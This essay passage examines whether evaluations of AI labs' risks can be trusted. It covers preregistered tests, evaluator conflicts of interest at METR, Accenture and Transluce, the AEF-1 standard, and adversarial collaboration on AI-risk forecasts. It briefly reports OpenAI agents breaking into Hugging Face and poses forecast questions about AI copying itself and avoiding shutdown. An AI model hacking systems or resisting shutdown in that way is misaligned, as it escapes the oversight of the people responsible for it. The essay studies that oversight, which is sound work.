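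*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, an American public agency. From around 2000, researchers had to register such trials and name their main outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. Twelve of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so without registration many more might have looked successful.

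This was a comparison over time, not an experiment. Over the same period, standard care for heart disease improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and journals adopted stricter reporting rules. However, the share of trials that used a placebo did not change, so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop. Industry co-sponsorship made no difference to how often trials succeeded. Researchers with public money apparently also made favorable choices when they were free to.

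Similar choices affect research on technology companies. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Meta and academics in which people who left Facebook before the 2020 election cast 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump. After the team corrected for testing many outcomes, the result had a p-value of 0.076, and they called it not significant. But Meta had accepted p-values of up to 0.1 when it studied its benefits for users' well-being. The correction was reasonable, but a company that sets a stricter standard for harms than for benefits will find fewer harms.

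To preregister an AI risk assessment, a lab would have to fix in advance which version of the model it will test, with what tools and computing power, how many attempts the model will get, what counts as success, and what result would delay the launch. The number of attempts alone can change the verdict. If a model breaks into a test network in 5 percent of attempts, the chance that it never succeeds in ten attempts is

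0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 percent

and in 50 attempts it is about 8 percent. A lab that could stop whenever it liked might stop after ten failures and honestly report that the model had never succeeded.

Preregistration would also have helped with Anthropic's doubling threshold. METR's estimate of the speedup depended heavily on its assumptions, so it matters who chooses them and when. A lab could still revise a badly worded threshold, as Anthropic did with the one for novel weapons, but it would also have to report the result under the old wording.

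Parts of a plan might be too dangerous to publish because they would describe how to attack a computer system or build a weapon. The lab could give the plan to an outside body before testing, which could later confirm whether the lab followed it. The lab should also be free to investigate surprises, as long as it labels those findings as unplanned. OpenAI's staff would have learned little from the Hugging Face break-in if they could have analyzed only what they expected.

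Researchers may depart from a plan even after publishing it. One of the preregistered studies of Meta and the 2020 election disclosed three dozen departures from its plan. It later emerged that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content while the research was under way. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. A company can also look at its data first and preregister only the studies whose results it expects to like. This would be a particular problem with AI labs, which test their models throughout training and will often know roughly how a model performs before they write the plan.

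## Can an evaluator be independent of the lab it evaluates?

Preregistration limits what a lab can do with its own tests, but the lab still runs them. Having an outside evaluator run them would help if the evaluator felt free to report a bad result. The best experiment on how to give evaluators that freedom took place in Indian factories.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat makes many polluting factories hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that moved a randomly chosen half of 473 factories to a new system.

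Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams went back to some of the factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust and soot, while repeat measurements put the true figure at about 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

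Some auditors worked in both systems at once and kept misreporting for the factories that paid them, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. But the changes were introduced together, so we don't know how much each contributed. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the change in how auditors were paid.

Some Gujarat auditors probably invented their numbers, because factories often paid them less than a proper audit cost. A fixed fee and the threat of a second visit should work well against fraud, but they may do less to correct the bias of an honest evaluator who likes the people at a lab and gives them the benefit of the doubt. Checking a chimney's emissions a second time is also much easier than checking an estimate of whether an AI system could escape human control.

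### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

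This wasn't an experiment, so Standard & Poor's could have become more lenient for another reason. But its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, such as those likely to bring in high fees. A general change of standards should have affected the other bonds too.

An agency doesn't need a bonus for good ratings to have a reason to give them, because it wants the customer to come back. Suppose an AI evaluator earns $2 million a year from a lab whatever it concludes, and that a harsh report raises the chance of losing next year's contract from 5 to 30 percent. The harsh report then has an expected cost of

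(0.30 − 0.05) × $2 million = $500,000

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception among other things, thinks labs should pay evaluators fairly. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo charges market rates, refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and keeps people with a financial interest off the work. These safeguards are sensible, but the evaluator in the example would satisfy all of them and still have $500,000 to lose.

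A lab's freedom to choose can cause trouble even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30 percent chance of overlooking a particular danger. If a lab hires all three and publishes only the most reassuring report, the chance that the public reads a report that missed the danger is

1 − 0.70³ ≈ 66 percent

To fix the problem in this example, the lab would have to announce whom it had hired before the results came in. A conflict-of-interest policy wouldn't help, because no evaluator has given in to pressure.

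### Outsiders at the labs in 2026

Outside evaluation of AI models began informally. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* described METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, and said they did not amount to meaningful oversight. By late 2026, evaluators had desks at some labs.

On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess whether the models are aligned. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

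Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work itself, although it thinks pooled or government money would be better. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company is doing this because neither source exists yet. That is true, but Anthropic could still put its own money in a trust and let the trustees choose the evaluator. It then couldn't dismiss an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

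Stanciuc also reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This gives Accenture a reason to want Claude to be safe. But Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, and a finding that Claude was dangerous could cost it sales. A firm of Accenture's size could easily survive losing the evaluation contract, so its wider business with Anthropic is probably the more serious conflict.

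On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), the company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and talking to Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into. OpenAI announced its own embedded assessors in November. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) says they include Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

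### METR's money

METR has published more about its finances and working conditions than most evaluators. It has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* argues that this wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent.

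The labs give METR free tokens, meaning free use of their models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no, and objects that tokens are the labs' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. Gyges accepts that METR would never resell the tokens but still considers them a gift.

He is right that METR would miss the tokens if a lab withdrew them. But any evaluator has to run the model it is testing, and it would be odd to make donors pay the lab for that. METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering. It could buy those at the normal price and accept free access only for the tests.

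METR's donors have indirect ties to the labs too. METR accepts money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose founder invested early in Anthropic. Gyges traces another $10 million from Coefficient Giving to METR through a program at the research organization RAND. He suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR from the start, but admits that he can't prove it. METR also receives money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. It bans gifts that lab employees make or direct, but the ban might not cover an employee who gave to such a fund without naming METR.

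Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, does take donations from lab employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees. The donors attached no conditions, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. It keeps anyone with a significant financial interest in a lab away from evaluations of that lab's systems. But this rule doesn't remove the organization's own dependence on these donations, and Transluce could lose far more money from a report that angered Anthropic's staff than from one that angered OpenAI's.

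Not all of METR's incentives favor the labs. It exists to study whether developers might lose control of AI, a risk that worries many of its donors. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the speed of AI research. A skeptic could say METR had found what worried donors wanted to hear, while Gyges could say a truly independent body would have been harsher. METR's conclusion is consistent with both suspicions, and also with METR having read the evidence correctly.

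### What a lab can keep out of a report

METR has worked with Anthropic under at least two sets of terms. Under one, it reviewed in October what Anthropic's August risk report said about misalignment, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions.

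This statement is reassuring about that review but gives little information about the veto. If a lab blocked the three harshest of ten reviews, the other seven could all truthfully carry the same statement, and nobody would see the blocked three. An evaluator who knows about the veto may also soften a draft before the lab reads it.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment of AI research that METR published on November 5. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

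Under these terms a lab can't hide an unwelcome verdict, but it can make the verdict less convincing by withholding details as commercial secrets. This matters little to readers who trust METR, but those who already suspect it of alarmism, or of favoring Anthropic, can't check the evidence and have no reason to change their minds. A neutral arbiter could decide which details are really commercial secrets, as judges do in lawsuits between competitors.

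An evaluator also can't report what it never sees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team for this assessment amounted to about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, who held about fifteen interviews. They were assessing a company with thousands of employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

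Under a newer, larger arrangement, six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use its internal tools, though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face cautions in the same story that access isn't enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Like the repeat visits in Gujarat, repeatable tests can show readers that something is wrong if a second team gets a different answer, even if readers can't judge the first team's motives.

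Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic invited METR and can ask it to leave. METR would then lose its best view of a frontier lab, so it has a reason to stay on good terms. Publicly expelling an evaluator would also embarrass Anthropic, particularly after its chief executive called for embedded evaluators at every lab. But a lab could instead answer questions slowly or offer the next project to another evaluator, and outsiders might never notice.

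### Friends, marriages and job offers

Gyges quotes METR as acknowledging that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. In 2016, the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle American regulators' charges that two of its partners had become too close to people at companies they audited.

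An evaluator's ties to a lab can include family ties. METR took part in the investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is a fair answer to the complaint about the investigation, but the investigator would have a clear conflict of interest in any new assessment of OpenAI.

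AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to testing frontier models. This is partly an excuse, but expertise does matter. Suppose a complete outsider would find 40 percent of a lab's serious problems and report all of them, while a former employee would find 80 percent and keep quiet about a quarter of those. The former employee would still report more:

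0.80 × 0.75 = 60 percent

The public would learn more from the outsider only if the former employee kept quiet about more than half of what she found. Excluding everyone with ties could therefore leave the public knowing less. The example can't show who should do the work, because nobody has measured these percentages for AI evaluators.

An evaluator who might take a job at a lab has a more direct conflict of interest than one who used to work there. METR disclosed that one of the people who worked on its November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. Research on credit ratings gives some reason to worry about this. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), by Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia, studied rating analysts who went on to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies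 did, but they didn't inflate their ratings of other companies.

The prospect of a job can also encourage accurate work. *The Job Rating Game* (Elisabeth Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts from Moody's. An AI lab that wants skilled evaluators may reward accuracy in the same way. But this incentive is weakest when evaluators are judging the lab they hope to join, because their report affects that lab directly.

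METR found Anthropic's August wording too reassuring, so the job discussions evidently didn't get Anthropic the verdict it might have preferred. But we can't tell how the assessor affected the details. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff should imagine publishing the full details of a conflict and consider whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many readers probably would if an assessor was in active job talks with the company under assessment. Disclosing the talks was better than hiding them, but METR could also have taken the assessor off the project.

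### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR and Transluce, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. Evaluators who follow it must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, disclose potential conflicts in their reports, and confirm that the system's developer did not control them organizationally or financially. A checklist lists particular conflicts, such as someone on the evaluation working for the developer or a direct competitor.

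Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, attacked the Forum's claim to independence in November. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) mapped the Forum members' links to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism. He found that billionaires invest in the companies and fund the charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to oil companies' investors paying for the groups that inspect oil companies.

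People involved with the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second post on December 3, arguing that the standard has large gaps.

The first gap concerns timing. The checklist question covers only evaluators who "simultaneously work" for the developer, so METR could correctly answer "No" for the assessor who was discussing a job with Anthropic. The question also doesn't cover people who recently left a lab. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months, and AEF-1 could easily include a similar question.

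One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. This is a real omission, but it isn't clear which way the job would have biased him. When he left, Cunningham complained that OpenAI was turning his team into its advocacy arm, so a reader might suspect him of being too harsh on the company.

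AEF-1 also doesn't expressly rule out control by rivals of the company under evaluation, only control by the company itself. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work on that ground alone. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that there is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. An investor in Goodfire might also want it to keep OpenAI as a customer, which would give Goodfire a reason to go easy on OpenAI. For comparison, American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion of a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations.

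Bak-Coleman also criticizes AEF-1 for being lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues, for letting donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and for doing nothing about an evaluator's hope of being invited back. Donors' stakes would be easy to add to a disclosure form. The hope of being invited back is harder to address, because every evaluator who depends on a lab's permission has it, and a sentence disclosing it would look the same in every report.

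He has shown that the standard would miss important conflicts, and that readers shouldn't treat twelve evaluators who share donors and staff as twelve independent opinions. He hasn't shown that any of the evaluations reached a wrong or softened conclusion. He says his concern is partly whether the public can regard the evaluators as legitimate, and the ties can damage that legitimacy even if every report is accurate.

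### Who chooses, who pays and who can end the work

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who decides on redactions | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab-paid, such as Accenture at Anthropic | The lab | The lab | Usually the lab, under the contract | The lab |
| Donor-funded, such as METR at Anthropic | The lab and the evaluator, by agreement | Donors, while the lab supplies free tokens | The lab, though METR can say that it happened | The lab |
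| Pooled | A central body, perhaps by lot | All the labs, through a shared fund | The fund's rules could name an arbiter | Nobody, if membership is binding |
| Government | A public agency | Taxpayers, or the labs through fees | The agency, under secrecy laws | Only lawmakers or courts, if the law requires access |

The lab-paid and donor-funded designs differ only in who pays. METR's refusal of lab money removes one incentive, but Anthropic still decides whether METR gets access, for how long, and what it can publish in detail. In the Gujarat experiment, factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors, so we can't tell from it how much changing only who pays would help.

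Nuclear regulation suggests that who chooses the evaluator matters more than who pays. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and Bak-Coleman notes that the Forum's idea of embedded evaluators borrows from them. The commission recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, so the industry pays for its own inspections. But a plant can't pick its inspector or dismiss one who finds a problem. The commission also limits how long an inspector stays at one plant, which gives inspectors less time to form friendships with the staff.

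A pool wouldn't cost the labs much. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about $67 billion a year, so a fee of 0.1 percent would bring in about $67 million a year. At $500,000 per evaluator, including equipment and overhead, that would pay for about 134 people. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges.

Assigning evaluators at random would be harder than paying them. Gujarat had many auditors who could measure dust, but few organizations can assess a frontier model, and many of the people in them know one another. If most qualified evaluators have friends at Anthropic, random assignment will usually select someone who does. Whoever runs the pool would need to train new evaluators or recruit them from fields such as computer security and accident investigation.

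It would also need repeat checks. If a second team redid a random fifth of all evaluations, an organization that shaded its results would face at least one check in ten reports with a probability of

1 − 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 89 percent

Checks that repeat an evaluator's measurements could cover hacking tests, incident records and whether a lab kept its promises. They couldn't show whether the evaluator's estimate of catastrophic risk was too low, because that estimate doesn't rest on a measurement that anyone could repeat.

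Unlike a private evaluator, a government can demand access. But if it only asks for voluntary cooperation, its testers depend on the lab's goodwill, as METR does. Officials may also want AI companies to succeed for economic or political reasons, and they can end an awkward investigation more quietly than a lab could expel METR. A public evaluator therefore needs some protection from its own government, such as a fixed budget and the right to publish.

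### New requirements for auditors

In September 2026, the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself. "These people are not 12-year-olds," an official told Curi. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, objected that the labs' openness depended on their goodwill.

Later that month, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know all the standards. They will also choose and presumably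 pay the auditors themselves, as the factories did under Gujarat's old system.

Illinois has gone further than the Accord by making audits compulsory. It is the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A lab there won't be able to avoid an audit by withdrawing its cooperation. But an audit can be legally required without the auditor being independent, as happened with Gujarat's factories. If developers choose their own auditors, a multi-year contract they can't cancel would at least reduce the pressure on auditors to please them before the next renewal.

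## Can adversarial collaboration reduce the disagreement?

An outside evaluator can repeat a test of an AI's hacking ability, but an estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe depends on judgment, and each side suspects that money or loyalty has biased the other side's judgment. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand which results would count against each of them. Each side then watches for choices that favor the other's view, which a colleague might let pass.

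### How the method works

Many adversarial collaborations begin with each side stating the other's view in terms the other accepts. The opponents then choose an arbiter both trust and design an experiment for which their theories predict different results. They tell the arbiter what they expect, what would change their minds, and how they would interpret an unwelcome result. The arbiter collects the data and keeps control of it. Since people often find flaws in a test only after they dislike its result, each side may propose one more experiment. Everyone publishes together, with separate discussions of limited length if they still disagree. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other.

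Most of these rules come from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). The three researchers thought the method was new, but four months later they apologized in an *Erratum* (2001) to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had published a similar collaboration in 1988.

The 2001 dispute concerned a fictional woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people thought Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This breaks a basic rule of probability,

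P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Ralph Hertwig suspected that some people understood "bank tellers and active feminists" as two groups added together, as in "friends and colleagues". He predicted that the error would disappear with the wording "bank tellers and are active feminists". Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, had separate groups of students estimate how many of 100 people like Linda fitted each description. In the first experiment, students also estimated the number of high school teachers. Their average estimates were 40 with Hertwig's wording and 25 for bank tellers, as Kahneman had predicted. Hertwig then proposed dropping the question about teachers, and the averages became 22 and 21, as he had predicted. Kahneman proposed adding five extra questions, and the error returned (23 against 14). Neither had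 expected the extra questions to matter so much. Both admitted that their theories had limits, but they still disagreed about the explanation.

### One reconciliation and one standoff

Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that people's everyday happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a smartphone app to ask people how they felt during the day, reported that it kept rising past that income. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, again with Mellers as arbiter.

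In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers concluded that each side had been partly right. Happiness rose with income only up to about $100,000 among the least happy people, but kept rising among everyone else. The 2010 survey had used yes-or-no questions that couldn't distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, so in effect it had measured unhappiness. Killingsworth had looked at averages, which hid the pattern among the unhappy minority. The collaboration was easier because the data already existed and Killingsworth and Kahneman both accepted what the data measured.

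A test of two theories of consciousness went less smoothly. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the front of the brain plays an important part in this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts work together, and in humans it arises mainly toward the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and more neutral researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

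The results, published in *Nature* in April 2025, contradicted important predictions of both theories. The researchers did not find the lasting synchronization at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, and they mostly failed to find the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Neither side gave up its theory. After the team announced early results in 2023, more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, so the dispute, if anything, became more bitter.

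*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from a separate collaboration on consciousness, describes another difficulty. If every theory has to make a prediction about the same experiment, the researchers may end up testing something that isn't central to any of the theories.

Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found the work harder than an ordinary study but thought the result was better. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories. On changing people's minds, one said, "They just open them a little wider." Nobody who had dropped out of a collaboration replied, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is. Tetlock and Clark have also promoted the method.

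### The 2024 project on AI risk

Tetlock also worked on the most thorough attempt to apply the method to AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

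The institute recruited the skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, from its 2022 forecasting tournament. All had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1 percent, and they had stood out for their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. For the other group, the institute wanted people who would put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

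The participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for events that might change their minds. The institute paid them by the hour. It defined an existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the human population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

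| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the debate | 0.10 percent | 25 percent |
| The same, after the debate | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
| AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | 1 percent | 32 percent |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 30 percent | 40 percent |
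| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Little of the small convergence came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three did so because governments and the public began taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release. Five skeptics raised their estimates because they had changed their minds, and four lowered theirs.

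Each group could summarize the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap. They disagreed more about what counts as evidence. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and expected the world to change slowly. The concerned participants thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something as new as AI, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species extinct.

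They disagreed less about the distant future, as the table shows, and perhaps also less about what to do now. One skeptic said "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the same policies were called for whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent.

### Which events would change their minds?

The participants and staff came up with about 250 events that might change people's estimates, and the institute selected a few dozen for forecasts. Each person estimated how likely an event was and what probability they would give to catastrophe if the event happened. Almost all the events had a deadline of 2030. These are some of the median answers.

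| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens: skeptics | Chance it happens: concerned | Risk estimate if it happens: skeptics | Risk estimate if it happens: concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1 percent | 25 percent | 1 percent | 25 percent |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5 percent or more | 5 percent | 30 percent | 1 percent | 28 percent |
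| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3 percent | 20 percent | 0.1 percent | 6 percent |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 2 percent | 11.5 percent | 0.2 percent | 40 percent |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 20 percent | 10 percent | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |

Among the events with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for each group was a change of mind by people it already trusted. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly treat such a change as a sign of new evidence, though loyalty could also play a part.

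The METR question did most to bring the groups together. To measure this, the institute paired every skeptic with every concerned participant and calculated how far apart each pair would be after learning the answer. In the median pair, the skeptic started at 0.2 percent and the concerned participant at 22.9, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The gap would grow to 30.3 points if METR found the dangerous abilities and shrink to 19.2 if it didn't. Combining their forecasts gives about a 22 percent chance that METR would find them, so the expected gap is

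0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The answer would therefore close the gap by about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5 percent. Most of the reduction would come from the concerned participant worrying a little less if nothing alarming turned up.

The expected change had to be small. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising it to 1 percent, because

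0.10 × 1 percent = 0.1 percent

already accounts for the whole estimate. If METR did find those abilities, though, the median skeptic would become ten times as worried. An expected reduction of 5 percent is compatible with a large change after a surprise.

Many of these answers are rough, because participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions. The institute asked one question twice, about the risk after two AI disasters of increasing size. Concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37 percent when they answered quickly and 17 percent when they spent about an hour on it.

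### The funder's part in the project

Open Philanthropy did more than fund the project. Its staff recommended some of the concerned participants, chose reading for the skeptics and answered their questions. The reading included a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Open Philanthropy's researchers would also judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe and help decide which organizations were similar enough to METR to settle the METR question, roles a skeptic might reasonably want someone else to fill.

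If the funder wanted to convert the skeptics, it had very little success. The skeptics spent far more time on the project than the concerned group and read material from the funder's side, yet their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. The institute published this result, but the funder may still have influenced it by helping to choose which arguments the skeptics heard.

### What has happened since

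Most of the questions run until 2030, but the one about mathematics has probably been settled. The question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers was supposed to decide whether AI had supplied the key pieces. If the panel decides that it did, the skeptics made the better forecast, because they gave this a 20 percent chance and the concerned group gave it 10 percent.

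This should do little to settle the argument about catastrophe, because the skeptics had said such a breakthrough would barely change their estimate, and the concerned participants had said it would make them slightly less worried.

Another question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system costing at least $10 million after it sought power. The concerned group gave this a 30 percent chance and the skeptics 5 percent. The project's definition of seeking power includes hacking, but OpenAI's temporary pause in training after its agents' break-ins may not count as trying to disable a system. The break-ins also don't settle the METR question, which requires AI to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown.

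### Later attempts to find agreement

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The first group expected AI to transform the world within a decade, while the second expected gradual change. Both groups agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet and that nobody had solved alignment. They also agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems by itself, that developers should be more open and accept audits, and that governments should watch for AI secretly improving itself.

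The authors had built reputations on opposing forecasts, so their support for some of the same policies is informative. But the statement is a list of shared views, not a study with an arbiter and a test. Narayanan and Kapoor had written in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) also looked for shared goals in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argued that humanity needs to develop a way to live alongside AI without losing meaningful control, and needs enough stability between rival powers to do so. People could agree on both goals and still have very different estimates of the danger.

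*Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to map the arguments of prominent optimists and pessimists on the Lex Fridman podcast. Like the institute's project, it concluded that they disagreed mainly about causes and predictions, not moral values. This method takes much less effort than two months of debate, but podcast guests don't have to say what would change their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks several hundred AI scientists, company employees, economists and policy specialists for forecasts. The same people answer over several years, so although they don't have to design a test with an opponent, the institute can see whose short-term forecasts were accurate and who changed their long-term estimates afterward. If it also recorded changes of job and funding, it could begin to separate the effect of jobs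 and funding on people's views from the tendency of people with certain views to get certain jobs and funding.

### What the method can do about incentives

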